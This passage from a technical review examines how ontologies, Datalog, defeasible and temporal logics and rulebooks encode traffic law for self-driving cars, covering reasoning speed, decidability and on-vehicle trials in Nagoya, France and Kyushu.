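                     NOT EXISTS b IN blocks(b,l1)
```

Normally, the software has no record of anything blocking lane 1, so the ban applies. Once it adds the fact that the lorry is blocking the lane, the condition fails and the reasoner no longer derives the ban. An engineer can also define a clear lane as one with no known vehicle in it, which removes the need for a separate list.

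Of these two uses of negation, the one for the oncoming lane is riskier. If the perception software misses the lorry, the ban stays in force and the car obeys it, but if it misses an oncoming motorcycle, the reasoner treats that lane as clear and lets the car pull out. An engineer could therefore use negation for the blocked lane but require a positive fact for the oncoming lane, as for the kerb behind the parked van.

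Datalog also restricts how rules can use negation. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use for their maps, a relation can't depend on its own absence. This excludes an obvious rule for the narrow gap beside the lorry, that a car may go if no oncoming car may go. With one car on each side, the rule could let either go first but doesn't determine which. The engineer has to add a way to choose, such as by order of arrival. Qiu and colleagues applied negation to map data, such as lanes that end, so their tests don't show how well it handles exceptions to traffic law.

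### Letting one rule defeat another

With negation as failure, the engineer has to mention every exception in the rule it limits. Defeasible logic keeps the rule and its exceptions separate. A paper on traffic rules in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) lists its five components. Besides facts, there are strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which contrary evidence can defeat. Defeaters can block a conclusion but can't establish the opposite one, and superiority relations determine which rule wins a conflict. Deontic logic adds symbols for obligation, prohibition and permission. In the combined logic, the lorry scene needs two rules and a ranking:

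```
r1:  solidLine                ⇒  [F] cross
r2:  laneBlocked, clearView   ⇒  [P] cross
r2 > r1
```

[F] means crossing is forbidden, and [P] means it is permitted. When the lorry blocks the lane and the car has a clear view, both rules apply, and r2 takes precedence. Without the ranking, the reasoner would draw neither conclusion, whereas an OWL reasoner would report a contradiction or return both conclusions.

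Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023) used this logic in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*. One of the Australian state's rules forbids overtaking on the right of a vehicle that is signalling and turning right and displays a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign, unless overtaking is safe. Bhuiyan and colleagues broke the rules into short statements that are either true or false. An ontology stores data from a driving simulator, and SPARQL queries determine which statements are true. A separate reasoner called Turnip then applies the defeasible rules, so OWL supplies the facts but doesn't handle the exceptions. In their main example, Turnip prohibited the car from overtaking because the facts did not include that it had a clear view of approaching traffic. When the researchers added that fact, Turnip permitted overtaking.

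To test the system, Bhuiyan and colleagues had 32 drivers, including eight driving instructors, judge videos of 40 simulated manoeuvres, with ten people judging each one. In clear cases, the drivers agreed with the software 84% of the time on whether a manoeuvre was legal and 86% on the reason. In borderline cases, agreement was about 59% on both. The borderline result is not very informative because the researchers designed these cases to divide opinion, for example by setting the gap to 9 or 11 metres when the software calculated a safe distance of 10. The result for clear cases is more worrying, since drivers disagreed with the software in about one in six judgments. The software may have been right in some of these cases, as the participants understood the rules differently, but the test can't show this because the drivers' judgments were its only standard.

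### Ranking rules and measuring violations

A planner sometimes has to choose between manoeuvres that all break some rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook ranks rules by importance and measures how badly a manoeuvre violates each one. Avoiding a collision, for example, clearly ranks above using turn signals correctly. Some pairs of rules may have no ranking, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of protecting property and protecting animals.

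Suppose that the lorry will block the lane for ten minutes, and that the rulebook contains three rules, with the most important on the left. The numbers are invented:

| | Avoid collisions | Don't stand still for more than 60 seconds | Don't cross a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 540 seconds over | 0 |
| **Pass the lorry** | 0 | 0 | 30 metres across |

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares such scores starting with the most important rule, and considers a less important rule only if the options tie on all the more important ones. Neither passing the lorry nor waiting causes a collision, but waiting breaks the second rule, so the car passes. If the lorry were going to leave in 40 seconds, waiting would break no rule and the car would wait.

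The car's choice depends heavily on the 60-second limit. If the second rule were to avoid any delay, the car would cross the line to save one second, because even the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. If the last two rules changed places, it would wait for the full ten minutes. A rulebook therefore makes the car's priorities explicit but doesn't show that they are sensible. In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) also doubt that one ranking can suit every situation, and point out that switching between rankings requires further assumptions, which developers need to document.

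### Rules about what happens when

OWL has no built-in way to express that one thing must happen before another. Metric temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "until" and "at some point in the past", with time limits. An engineer could use it to replace the reference to a "nervous" driver with the condition that the car hasn't moved for 60 seconds.

In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke use this logic for exceptions to German traffic rules. A car at a red light normally has to stay behind the stop line, but it may cross the line to make way for an ambulance. In simplified notation, their formula is:

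```
always: atIntersection ∧ redLight
→ (stoppedAtLine) ∨ (priorityVehicleBehind ∧ crossesLine)
```

They used such formulas to check recorded trajectories, not to plan new ones. They tested two exceptions, one for the ambulance and one for a pedestrian on a crossing while the car's light is green. For each, they took a CommonRoad scenario in which the car behaves correctly and edited a copy so that the car behaves incorrectly. In the edited ambulance scenario, the car stays behind the line and the ambulance hits it.

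Manas and Paschke count this as a violation, but the printed formula allows it. A car that has stopped at the line satisfies the part before "or" (∨), whether or not an ambulance is behind it. The formula permits the car to make way but doesn't require it to. To require it, the formula would need a separate condition that applies whenever a priority vehicle is behind the car.

Checking one rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, so Manas and Paschke suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or pedestrian is present. They also assume that the car has detected the exceptional situation correctly. If the car failed to recognise an ambulance, it would neither run the check nor apply the exception.

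### The same lorry in another country

Morignot and Nashashibi treat passing the lorry as a deliberate breach of the rules, but in Britain it might be allowed. Slides on British driving rules by Whiteside (2021), from the self-driving company FiveAI, include a ban on overtaking across double lines if the line on the driver's side is solid. The driver may still cross it if necessary, provided the road is clear.

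*Ontology-based traffic scene modeling, traffic regulations dependent situational awareness and decision-making* (Buechel, Hinz and colleagues, 2017) presents a modular ontology for national differences in traffic rules. Engineers can keep the general description of traffic and exchange the national regulations. For example, a general rule could require a car to give way when it turns across the oncoming lane, and each country's module would specify whether that is a right turn, as in Japan, or a left turn, as in Germany. Grabowski and Wang recommend a similar structure for lane markings, with OpenXOntology as the shared core and a module for each country. Developers can also adapt a rulebook to a particular jurisdiction by adding rules or rankings.

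Buechel and colleagues evaluated their system on scenarios ranging from simple ones to complex city traffic, including police officers directing traffic and street railways crossing the road. The police officers are a useful test because their signals can override the usual rules. Switching between countries is simple, as Buechel and colleagues say, once the national modules exist. But somebody has to write each module, and a new one may need facts that the car doesn't yet produce. The British rule, for instance, works only if the software can determine that crossing the line is "necessary".

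### Legal terms without numbers

Some traffic rules are easy to formalise because they include exact numbers. According to Grabowski and Wang, German drivers passing a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. The rule for following distance in Whiteside's slides is harder to formalise. Drivers should at least double the usual two-second gap on wet roads, which at 50 kilometres an hour means increasing it from 28 to at least 56 metres. On icy roads they should increase it "still further", but the rule includes no figure for this.

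"Appropriate speed" is vaguer still. Suppose a driver can see 40 metres ahead on a bend, and an engineer defines an appropriate speed as one at which the car can stop within that distance. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the limit is about 56 kilometres an hour. If a wet road reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 46. The engineer chose the definition, the reaction time and the braking rates.

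Such choices can introduce errors that are hard to notice. One Queensland rule refers to a vehicle making a U-turn "from the centre of the road". Bhuiyan and colleagues test for this position with a formula that uses the vehicle's lane number and the total number of lanes. The formula correctly picks out the middle lane of a three-lane road, but neither lane of a two-lane road meets its condition, so the software never finds a vehicle at the centre on such a road.

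Salem and colleagues criticise direct translations of traffic law into logic because lawmakers often leave terms vague on purpose, and a formula hides the assumptions used to make those terms exact. Some German legal scholars have questioned whether such translations are valid.

An official machine-readable version of the law would at least spare each developer from translating it separately. LegalRuleML, an exchange format for legal rules, could be suitable. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains that it can represent obligations and defeasible rules, which a program can then convert into a particular logic. But LegalRuleML does not supply the official text, and Bhuiyan and colleagues, Manas and Paschke, and Sartor and Wyner, whose work on British rules appears below, all had to start from rules written for people. Even an official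 file would leave "appropriate speed" undefined unless lawmakers also agreed on how to calculate it.

### From a legal norm to a permitted manoeuvre

Salem and colleagues propose a way to keep track of these assumptions while a car is being designed. Developers first collect the requirements of the law and of the people affected, even if these conflict. For example, passengers might want the car to stop for a pedestrian only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians expect it to slow down early. The developers then resolve the conflicts one scenario at a time. They describe the scenario in one ontology and record in another how its conditions lead to manoeuvres. Rules derive the manoeuvres the car may perform, and a reasoner checks the whole specification for contradictions.

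For a pedestrian crossing, the links might look like this:

1. **Legal norm:** Drivers must let pedestrians use a marked crossing.
2. **Assumption:** A pedestrian standing beside the markings intends to cross.
3. **Modelled rule:** If a pedestrian intends to cross, an approaching car has to stop.
4. **Permitted manoeuvre:** The car stops before the crossing.

Suppose a child runs across the road a few metres from the markings, believing that cars have to stop there too. The developers can follow the links back from the manoeuvre and find that the assumption covered only people beside the markings. They can then change the assumption and see which rules depend on it. The links also help them comply with ISO 21448, a safety standard that requires developers to be able to trace a car's specification and design.

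Salem and colleagues applied the method to two scenarios under German law and found that writing down their assumptions helped them identify gaps. Two examples illustrate the method but do not show that it would remain manageable for a whole city. The reasoner also detects only contradictions, so if the developers misread the traffic code consistently, the specification will still pass.

### Who answers for the decision

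Grabowski and Wang argue that people can easily trace a decision when the traffic rules are explicit. Suppose the car passes the lorry and hits an oncoming motorcyclist. The derivation lists the rule that allowed the car to cross and the facts that met its conditions, including that the oncoming lane was clear. Investigators can see that the logic was correct and this fact was false. But the derivation doesn't show why the software classified the lane as clear, or whether the car should have waited for a better view. Investigators need the sensor data and the records of how the developers chose the thresholds to answer those questions.

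In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) describe how a derivation could serve as evidence. They write parts of Britain's Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that translates into the programming language Prolog. When a roadside camera detects a violation, a program called the validator acts as police officer or judge. It receives the car's view of its surroundings and the steps of the car's reasoning, then decides whether the circumstances excuse the violation. If they don't, the car loses points, which makes it less likely to break rules in future. Since nobody can list every excuse in advance, the car can submit excuses of its own.

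The validator is therefore only as reliable as the car's record. Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensor output is trustworthy, but if the car missed the motorcyclist, its record will show an empty lane and a good reason to cross. An independent recording could expose the error. The derivation also leaves out part of the decision. In their design, a machine-learning component proposes the action and the logic only checks it, so the record can show why the car was allowed to pass the lorry but not why it chose to pass instead of waiting.

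A derivation also doesn't determine who is responsible, and Sartor and Wyner leave liability for later work. Chan, Li and colleagues address part of this problem in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*. In their logic, the person in charge of an event can differ from whoever carries it out. For example, a rule could state that the software steers the car across the line but the company operating the car has the duty to make sure the way is clear. Lawmakers or courts would still have to decide that the company has this duty before an engineer could write the rule.

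## How fast the reasoning runs

A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers 11 metres every second, so it has little time to work out whether it must give way. In 2015 the Nagoya system took about 150 milliseconds to make a decision, while Hummel's reasoner could take about an hour for one intersection. Reasoning time depends on the number of facts, the number of rules and the kinds of statement the language allows.

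### Why reasoning takes time

A query only has to find stored facts, but a reasoner has to derive all the facts that follow from them, including ones that no other program will query.

The reconstructed rule for right turns has five variables: two cars, an intersection, a lane and an exit. The 1,218 individuals in the Nagoya dataset could fill them in about 2.7 quadrillion ways. A good reasoner avoids nearly all of these by starting with the condition that the fewest facts match. In this rule, that condition is the collision warning, which identifies both cars at once. One stored fact then gives the second car's lane, and another gives the exit. A reasoner that started with the lanes would have to check hundreds of them, almost all irrelevant.

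Some rules take a lot of computation even when the reasoner applies them efficiently, because they produce so many facts. One of the BMW rules calculates the straight-line distance between two points and stores it as a new individual with four facts. As printed, the rule applies to every pair of points, so a hundred points produce 40,000 facts and a thousand produce 4 million, about 110 times the size of the whole Nagoya dataset.

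Rules also trigger one another, so the reasoner works in rounds until a round adds nothing new. In a line of ten cars, for example, only the first may be close enough to a stop line to have to stop there. The first round derives that this car must stop, and each of the next nine rounds derives the same for the next car back. The eleventh round adds nothing new, so the reasoner finishes.

Statements containing "or" can take much longer to reason over. If the only information is that each of ten lanes leads left, straight on or right, a reasoner has to check 59,049 combinations in the worst case, and every extra lane triples the number. Hummel's ontology relied on this kind of reasoning to find the car's lane.

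Using probabilities also adds computation. The survey *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) notes that one ontology-based method used probabilities to predict behaviour over longer periods, but that computational delays hindered real-time control.

### What the theory guarantees

OWL combined with unrestricted SWRL rules is undecidable, which means that no program can finish with the right answer for every ontology and set of rules. A reasoner may still finish on a particular set of 14 rules, but an engineer who adds a fifteenth has no general proof that it will still do so.

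Part of the problem is that the reasoner can infer unnamed individuals. If every lane must lead to another lane, for example, it can infer an unnamed lane after the last one on the map, then another after that, and so on. An OWL reasoner can normally detect this and stop, but unrestricted rules can link the unnamed lanes in ways that prevent it from detecting the repetition.

"DL-safe" rules apply only to named individuals, which makes the combination decidable again. Pellet, the reasoner that Armand and colleagues used, treats SWRL rules this way. As a result, a rule doesn't apply to a lane that must exist but isn't in the map. This matters little for right of way, since the software names every car and lane it knows about. But DL-safety doesn't prevent every endless calculation. O'Connor's rule that keeps raising a person's age by one still never stops, because it creates new numbers rather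 than new individuals.

Even when a reasoner is certain to finish, it can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With OWL 2 RL, a restricted version of OWL for large amounts of data, reasoning time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts if the ontology stays the same. For example, going from 10 lanes to 20 multiplies the work by 8 if the work grows with the cube of the number of lanes, but by 59,049 if each added lane triples it.

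To get this guarantee, engineers have to give up two kinds of statements: those that conclude "A or B" and those that conclude that some unnamed thing exists. For example, they could not write that the car is in one of three lanes and leave the reasoner to eliminate two. Polynomial time can also be slow. For a rule with five variables, doubling the number of individuals could multiply the work by 32.

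Qiu and colleagues use OWL 2 RL with Datalog rules for their maps. Their transfer rules go beyond plain Datalog because they create new individuals. Such rules could run forever if each new individual triggered the creation of another. In the BMW design, creation stops after one step because the rules use a road part in the supplier's vocabulary to create one in the general vocabulary, which doesn't trigger the rules again.

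### Measured times

The table collects times for reasoning and queries in three systems. They leave out the time for perception and for planning a path.

| System | Year | Task | Time | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault | 2014 | Apply 14 rules to a small scene | 71 ms on average | Laptop with a 1.9 GHz Celeron processor and 4 GB of memory |
| Nagoya | 2015 | Derive and retrieve a driving command | About 150 ms on average | – |
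| Nagoya, another measurement | 2015 | Make a driving decision | 99 ms on average, from 79 to 312 ms | – |
| Nagoya | 2015 | Answer a speed query | 11 ms | – |
| Nagoya | 2015 | Reason with the rules | 177 ms | – |
| BMW | 2020 | Answer routine map queries | Under 50 ms on average, 104 ms at the peak | Virtual machine on a 1.8 GHz Core i7 laptop processor, with 15 GB of memory |
| BMW | 2020 | Delete expired road | 111 ms at the same point in the drive | Same |
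| BMW | 2020 | Load a map tile | 1,653 ms at the same point in the drive | Same |

The times in the table aren't directly comparable because the systems did different jobs. Armand and colleagues at Renault used a scene with two cars, a pedestrian, a crossing and a stop intersection, while the Nagoya knowledge base contained a map of part of a city. Zhao and colleagues also don't say what computer they used to get 150 ms. The most useful comparison is between the two Nagoya tasks that took 11 and 177 ms, because it shows how much faster it is to look up a fact than to derive one.

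At 40 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.7 metres in 150 ms and 3.5 metres in 312 ms. Braking from that speed at 5 metres per second squared takes about 12 metres, so these delays lengthen the stop by roughly 14% and 28%. If another car is approaching at the same speed, the gap shrinks by 6.9 metres in 312 ms.

The longest time in the table, the 1,653 ms the BMW prototype takes to load a tile, is probably the least serious. The prototype starts loading when the known road ends 5 kilometres ahead. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels 60 metres during the load and needs more than two minutes to reach the end of the known road.

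### The slowest decision

The slowest decision took 312 ms, which matters more than the average of 99 ms. Suppose the path planner needs each decision within 200 ms. An average decision arrives well within that limit, but one that takes 312 ms arrives after the planner has already had to do something else. A car that makes two decisions a second makes 7,200 an hour, so if one in a thousand is too slow, about seven arrive late every hour.

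Reasoning is also likely to be slow when the car most needs a prompt answer, such as at a busy intersection, where there are more road users, more relations between them and more rules that apply. In the BMW test, queries, deletion and loading were all slow at the same point in the drive, and Qiu and colleagues attribute the slower queries to the amount of data loaded.

The next intersection may take longer than the measured maximum of 312 ms. Armand and colleagues give only an average, and they ran Pellet through a Java library. Java programs occasionally pause to free memory, which can delay an answer even in a simple scene. Qiu and colleagues started measuring after a warm-up run, so their figures may omit some of the delay just after startup.

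The car therefore needs a planned response to a missed deadline. Keeping the previous command is safe if that command was "Give Way", but not if it was "Go" and a new car has just appeared.

### Waiting for the next position

A faster reasoner would have shortened the car's response time only slightly in the trial by Armand and colleagues, because the car's GPS receiver delivered only two positions a second. If the car came within range of a stop line just after an update, almost 500 ms passed before the next position arrived, and the reasoner then took another 71 ms. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 7.9 metres in that time, and an instantaneous reasoner would reduce that distance by only 1 metre.

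If GPS gave ten positions a second instead of two, the longest delay would fall from 571 to 171 ms, in which time the car would travel 2.4 metres. Software can also use motion sensors to estimate the position between GPS updates. At 20 positions a second, a new one would arrive every 50 ms. A reasoner that needs 71 ms would fall behind, and only then would it be the main thing to improve.

### Loading only the nearby roads

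The Nagoya group made its system faster by giving the reasoner a smaller knowledge base. The 2016 version selects part of the knowledge base by using a SPARQL query to find the road segments connected to the car's position and adding the SWRL rules it needs there (Mohamed, Farah and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge Graphs*). The 2017 version used a knowledge base one twentieth to one tenth of the earlier size and ran almost ten times faster, according to *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019).

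A reduction of this size would leave about 1,800 to 3,600 of the 36,424 triples in the 2015 dataset. If the same speed-up applied to the 150 ms decision, the decision would take about 15 ms, and the car would travel 17 centimetres during it instead of 1.7 metres.

The selection may leave out something relevant. Suppose it includes only the first 50 metres of a side road, and the car needs 5 seconds to turn. Another car approaching on the side road at 60 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in that time, so it may be outside the selection when the turn begins and still reach the junction before the turn ends. The software can't assign a car outside the selection to a lane or apply a right-of-way rule to it. The selection also depends on the car's estimated position, so the system may load the wrong surroundings if the estimate places the car on the wrong road.

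### Running the reasoner separately

Armand and colleagues recommend running the reasoner asynchronously, as in *Asynchronous real-time framework for knowledge-based intersection assistance*, so that the rest of the software doesn't wait for it. The car can then keep steering and checking for obstacles many times a second, even if a new right-of-way decision arrives only every 150 ms.

Other programs should still wait for the reasoner to finish before reading the results. If "Go" and "Give Way" have separate rules, the reasoner might derive "Go" because of one car before it derives "Give Way" because of another, and a program that reads the results in between would find only "Go".

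Asynchronous reasoning keeps the other software running but doesn't produce the decision any sooner. Suppose each run takes 150 ms and the next starts immediately. A decision based on sensor data from time 0 is ready at 150 ms and stays in use until the next one replaces it at 300 ms. By then the data are 300 ms old, and a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour has moved 3.3 metres. Engineers can timestamp each decision and discard it after a certain age, but they still need a faster component to react to a car that appears in the meantime.

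### Updating conclusions instead of starting again

Most of the facts a car reasons over don't change from one moment to the next. If ten nearby vehicles each have four changing facts, such as speed and lane, only 40 facts need updating, about 0.1% of the number in the Nagoya dataset. An incremental reasoner keeps its earlier conclusions and works out only what the changes affect.

Adding facts is relatively easy, because the reasoner needs to consider only rules with at least one condition that a new fact meets. Deletion is harder because, as *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017) explains, a conclusion may have more than one reason. Suppose the ego vehicle has to slow down both because a pedestrian is near a crossing and because the car in front has to stop. If the car in front then turns onto another road, a standard algorithm called DRed first deletes everything that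 depended on that car, including the duty to slow down. It then finds that the duty still holds because of the pedestrian and restores it. A program that read the facts between these two steps would wrongly find no duty to slow down.

A reasoner does extra work when the same thing has different names. If it has inferred that "egolane" and lane 12 are the same, it can store each fact under one name instead of both. But when the car changes lanes, it has to separate the names again. *Combining Rewriting and Incremental Materialisation Maintenance for Datalog Programs with Equality* (Motik, Nenov and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to use single names together with incremental updating. In their experiments, updates could be several orders of magnitude faster than with either technique alone.

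Qiu and colleagues chose the reasoner RDFox for the BMW maps because it was the only system they knew of that combined incremental reasoning with rules about missing facts. They used Datalog rules for the general map, where the system keeps its conclusions and can update them. They used SPARQL queries in the temporary stores for new map tiles, which the system soon discards, because the queries were faster there than Datalog rules.

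Incremental reasoning has to keep all these conclusions in memory, and Datalog can't express everything that full OWL can. The saving also depends on how far a change spreads. When the first car in a long queue drives off, one deleted fact may affect the duties of every car behind it.

For rules with time limits, such as one that applies after a car has stood still for 60 seconds, the reasoner also has to update the periods during which each fact is true. *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025) presents a way to do this in a version of Datalog that supports such rules. In its worked example, the method compares a fixed number of facts after a change, whereas recomputing everything would go through all of them.

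### Turning rules into a table

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the action for each. For example, the command in one row might be "Give Way" if the car is turning right, an oncoming car is in a lane that leads straight on, and there is a collision warning. During the drive, the software only has to find the matching row.

*Construction and evaluation of a decision-making system for autonomous cars* (Miyazaki, Mii and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that automatically converts an ontology and its rules into a decision table. The table gave equivalent results about 40 times faster than the ontology and rules did. At that rate, a decision that took 150 ms would take about 4 ms.

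Rules are hard to convert into a simple table because a rule can apply to any number of cars, while the table has a fixed number of columns. If each oncoming car needs two yes-or-no columns, five cars need ten columns, which allow 1,024 combinations, although many of these can share a row. A table built for three cars doesn't cover a fourth. The conversion program can replace a rule's variables with the objects already in its data, but it then has to allow for cars that appear later.

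A table with only "yes" and "no" also can't represent "unknown", so engineers have to add a third value or decide in advance how to treat a hidden kerb. They have to regenerate the table whenever they change a traffic rule. They should also keep the original rules, because a matching row gives the command without the conclusions that led to it.

### Timings from recent systems

Some systems from 2025 and 2026 build graphs of the traffic scene quickly, but they don't run OWL reasoners. In *G-MARK* (2026), Gupta, Gungor and Rosing combine detections from several connected cars into a knowledge graph that records which car saw each object. After perception, most tasks took 10.3 to 14.2 ms on a CPU, and motion tasks took about 33 ms. Small learned components produce the answers from the graph, so these times don't show how long a reasoner would take to apply traffic law.

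Running a language model can add far more delay than building the graph. *GraphPilot* took about 40 ms to generate a scene graph on an Nvidia L40S graphics card. When the driving model received the full graph as text, its typical response time rose from 56.9 to 1,259 ms. A car at 40 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in 1,259 ms. The preferred version of *GraphPilot* therefore uses the graphs only in training. *KLDrive* takes an average of 1.26 seconds to answer a question on an Nvidia RTX A6000, but it is meant for analysing scenes offline, not for planning during a drive.

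BMW has run RDFox on a computer inside a BMW iX to recognise regular trips, and on a server to warn of traffic jams. *A Knowledge Layer in Data-Centric Architectures in the Automotive Industry* (Qiu, Ayara and Muehlbauer, 2023) reports that the inferences worked but gives no reasoning times. Speed is also less critical for a traffic-jam warning, which can arrive a second late without causing a crash.

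## What tests on vehicles have shown

Researchers in Nagoya, France and Kyushu have tested ontology-based reasoning on real cars. The tests show that a reasoner can work with real sensor data and reach sensible conclusions fast enough for slow city driving. They do not show how often it makes a wrong decision.

"Tested on a vehicle" can mean several things. For the car waiting to turn right in Nagoya, researchers can record sensor data while a person drives and run the reasoner on the recording afterwards. They can repeat this test every time they change a rule, but a premature "Go" has no effect because the human driver has already waited. They can also run the reasoner during the drive and show its conclusions to the driver, who can ignore a bad one. If the reasoner's commands control the car, a wrong "Go" can put it in front of oncoming traffic, but the researchers also learn how the path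 planner responds when the command changes halfway through the turn.

The choice of road also matters because on a closed road, the driver of the oncoming car is usually a colleague who knows what is about to happen.

### Nagoya

The Nagoya group first tested the speed warning, using a driving simulator and data recorded with a sensor-equipped car, and found that the system detected speeding promptly. Such a test is fairly easy to judge because the right answer depends only on the car's speed and the limit. A mistake is also fairly harmless because the system only warns the driver, who still controls the accelerator.

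In 2015, Zhao and colleagues reported a field test of both the speed warning and the intersection decisions with what they called an intelligent vehicle. They designed the intersection system to send commands to a path planner, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the car followed those commands during the test or a person drove. The first tests probably covered few kinds of intersection, because in another paper that year they still planned to include various types in later evaluations.

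The 2017 feasibility study is the group's main test of intersection decisions. In its abstract, Zhao and colleagues write that the system "can promptly make safety decisions in real-world driving". The abstract doesn't name the test site or vehicle, compare the system with another, or say whether the car acted on the decisions. It supports the claim that the system can produce decisions in time on real roads, but it doesn't give the number of situations or wrong decisions needed to calculate an error rate.

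Comparing the ontology with a simpler program would be useful because even a crude program can score well at intersections. Suppose a trial has 30 encounters with other cars, and the ego vehicle has to wait in 20 of them. A program that always outputs "Give Way" is right 20 times, answers instantly and never sends the car into another's path. The ontology can do better only in the other 10 encounters, where the ego vehicle has priority. A single accuracy figure would not show this, so researchers should count wrong "Go" commands, which are dangerous, separately from needless "Give Way" commands, which only cause delay.

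### Nine moments on a closed road

The trial by Armand and colleagues is smaller but much better documented. They drove a passenger car behind a second car on closed roads. Ahead were a crossing with a pedestrian standing beside it and, a few metres further on, a stop intersection. Sensors measured the positions of the lead car and the pedestrian, while the crossing and the intersection came from an OpenStreetMap map. As the cars moved, the reasoner updated the classes that represent what the driver should be aware of.

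Armand and colleagues describe the approach as a series of nine moments:

| Moment | What happens | Change in the ego vehicle's classes |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | The ego vehicle is following the lead car, and both are far from the pedestrian and the stop | None |
| t1 | The lead car comes within 5 seconds of the pedestrian | + Pedestrian before 1 leader |
| t2 | The lead car comes within 5 seconds of the stop | + Stop before 1 leader |
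| t3 | The ego vehicle comes within 5 seconds of the pedestrian | + Pedestrian ahead |
| t4 | The ego vehicle comes within 5 seconds of the stop | + Stop ahead |
| t5 | The lead car passes the pedestrian | − Pedestrian before 1 leader |
| t6 | The lead car passes the stop | − Stop before 1 leader |
| t7 | The ego vehicle passes the pedestrian | − Pedestrian ahead |
| t8 | The ego vehicle reaches the stop | − Stop ahead |

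Each class appears once and disappears once, in the right order. With perfect distances, as in the hand-typed scene, this follows directly from the rules. In this test, the distances came from real sensors, a map and an ordinary automotive GPS receiver, and they were evidently accurate enough for this approach.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much earlier the driver could be warned. A conventional assistance system, as Armand and colleagues describe it, would consider the pedestrian only at t5. The ontology does so at t1, when the lead car is 5 seconds away, so the driver gains about 5 seconds if the lead car keeps its speed, and more if it slows down. This estimate relies on their description of conventional systems, because they didn't run one on the same approach to measure the difference.

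The ontology never controlled the car. No driver received a warning either, because Armand and colleagues had not yet connected the reasoner to the program that checks the driver's awareness. It's unclear whether the reasoner ran during the drive, because they describe a real-time implementation on a vehicle but refer in their conclusion to data recorded on one.

The trial scenario also left some of the 14 rules unused. One of these, perhaps the most important for safety, requires a vehicle to stop if it is about to reach a pedestrian walking on the road. The pedestrian in the trial stayed beside the road, so the trial did not test this rule on real sensor data.

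### Kyushu and the plan for public roads

A project in Kyushu, which also involved Ryutaro Ichise of the Nagoya work, came closer to having an ontology control the car. Hashimoto, Ishida and colleagues built a reasoner into the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting a robot's software components. Their 2018 paper, *On-Vehicle Danger Forecast System based on Knowledge-based Artificial Intelligence*, describes the result as a module "to control a real vehicle". Their test situation was avoiding a pedestrian at a crossroads.

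The paper's English and Japanese abstracts differ on how the reasoner's speed was measured. The English one says the test used the real vehicle. The Japanese one mentions a knowledge base modelled on a real environment, which was used to find out what slows the reasoning down. Both may be true if the reasoner ran in the car on facts that the researchers had prepared. In that case, the test would show that the reasoner can be part of a working car's software, but not that the car can recognise a pedestrian and decide what to do without help. Neither abstract gives the number of runs or failures.

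*Research on an Interpretable Autonomous Driving System Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI* (Wagatsuma, 2017), a set of slides from March 2017, lists a public-road demonstration among the project's tasks and shows planned test courses of 3 and 11 kilometres. The car was limited to 30 to 40 kilometres an hour because the reasoning took about 300 milliseconds. Driving slowly is a sensible precaution, but it also makes the test easier. The braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour is more than twice that at 40, so a good result at 40 wouldn't show that the car could do as well at 60.

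According to the slides, conventional self-driving methods can work on roads reserved for motor vehicles, which make up about 4.2% of a 220,000-kilometre network in Japan. Wagatsuma hoped that an interpretable system could open up the remaining 95.8%. However, that network excludes municipal roads, which include most of the narrow streets and small intersections for which the Nagoya group wrote its rules. The two planned courses, 14 kilometres in total, would have covered less than 0.01% of the network.

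In *Implementing an Ontology-Based Decision-Making System for Automated Driving in Autoware*, Miyoshi, Ishida and colleagues proposed moving the reasoner from the group's own software to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, to make it usable in any vehicle. Other groups could then test the reasoner on their own cars and look for mistakes that its developers hadn't anticipated.

In January 2026, Kyushu Institute of Technology (2026) announced further ontology work by Wagatsuma's group in *A New Framework for Integrating High-Precision Map Data with the Judgement of Skilled Drivers*. Researchers measured where bus drivers looked and how they moved while driving, and used an ontology to record how the drivers responded to nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The framework, developed jointly with the map company Aisan Technology, adds this knowledge to a lane map. Its stated uses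 include analysing complicated driving scenarios and supporting simulation. Because people drove the buses, the measurements are evidence about good drivers, and a car that used them would still need to be tested.

### Public roads without an ontology

The nearest evidence from ordinary traffic comes from cars that used detailed lane maps and hand-written behaviour rules but no OWL. In August 2013, a Mercedes-Benz S-Class with a safety driver at the wheel drove about 100 kilometres from Mannheim to Pforzheim, through cities and villages, along the route of Bertha Benz's 1888 car journey. Engineers had mapped the lanes in advance, and a state machine chose the car's behaviour. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as "waiting at a junction", and moves to another when conditions written by engineers are met.

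Three years earlier, the Stadtpilot project at the Technical University of Braunschweig had tested a converted Volkswagen Passat in traffic on the city's inner ring road. That car also had a detailed map and a safety driver.

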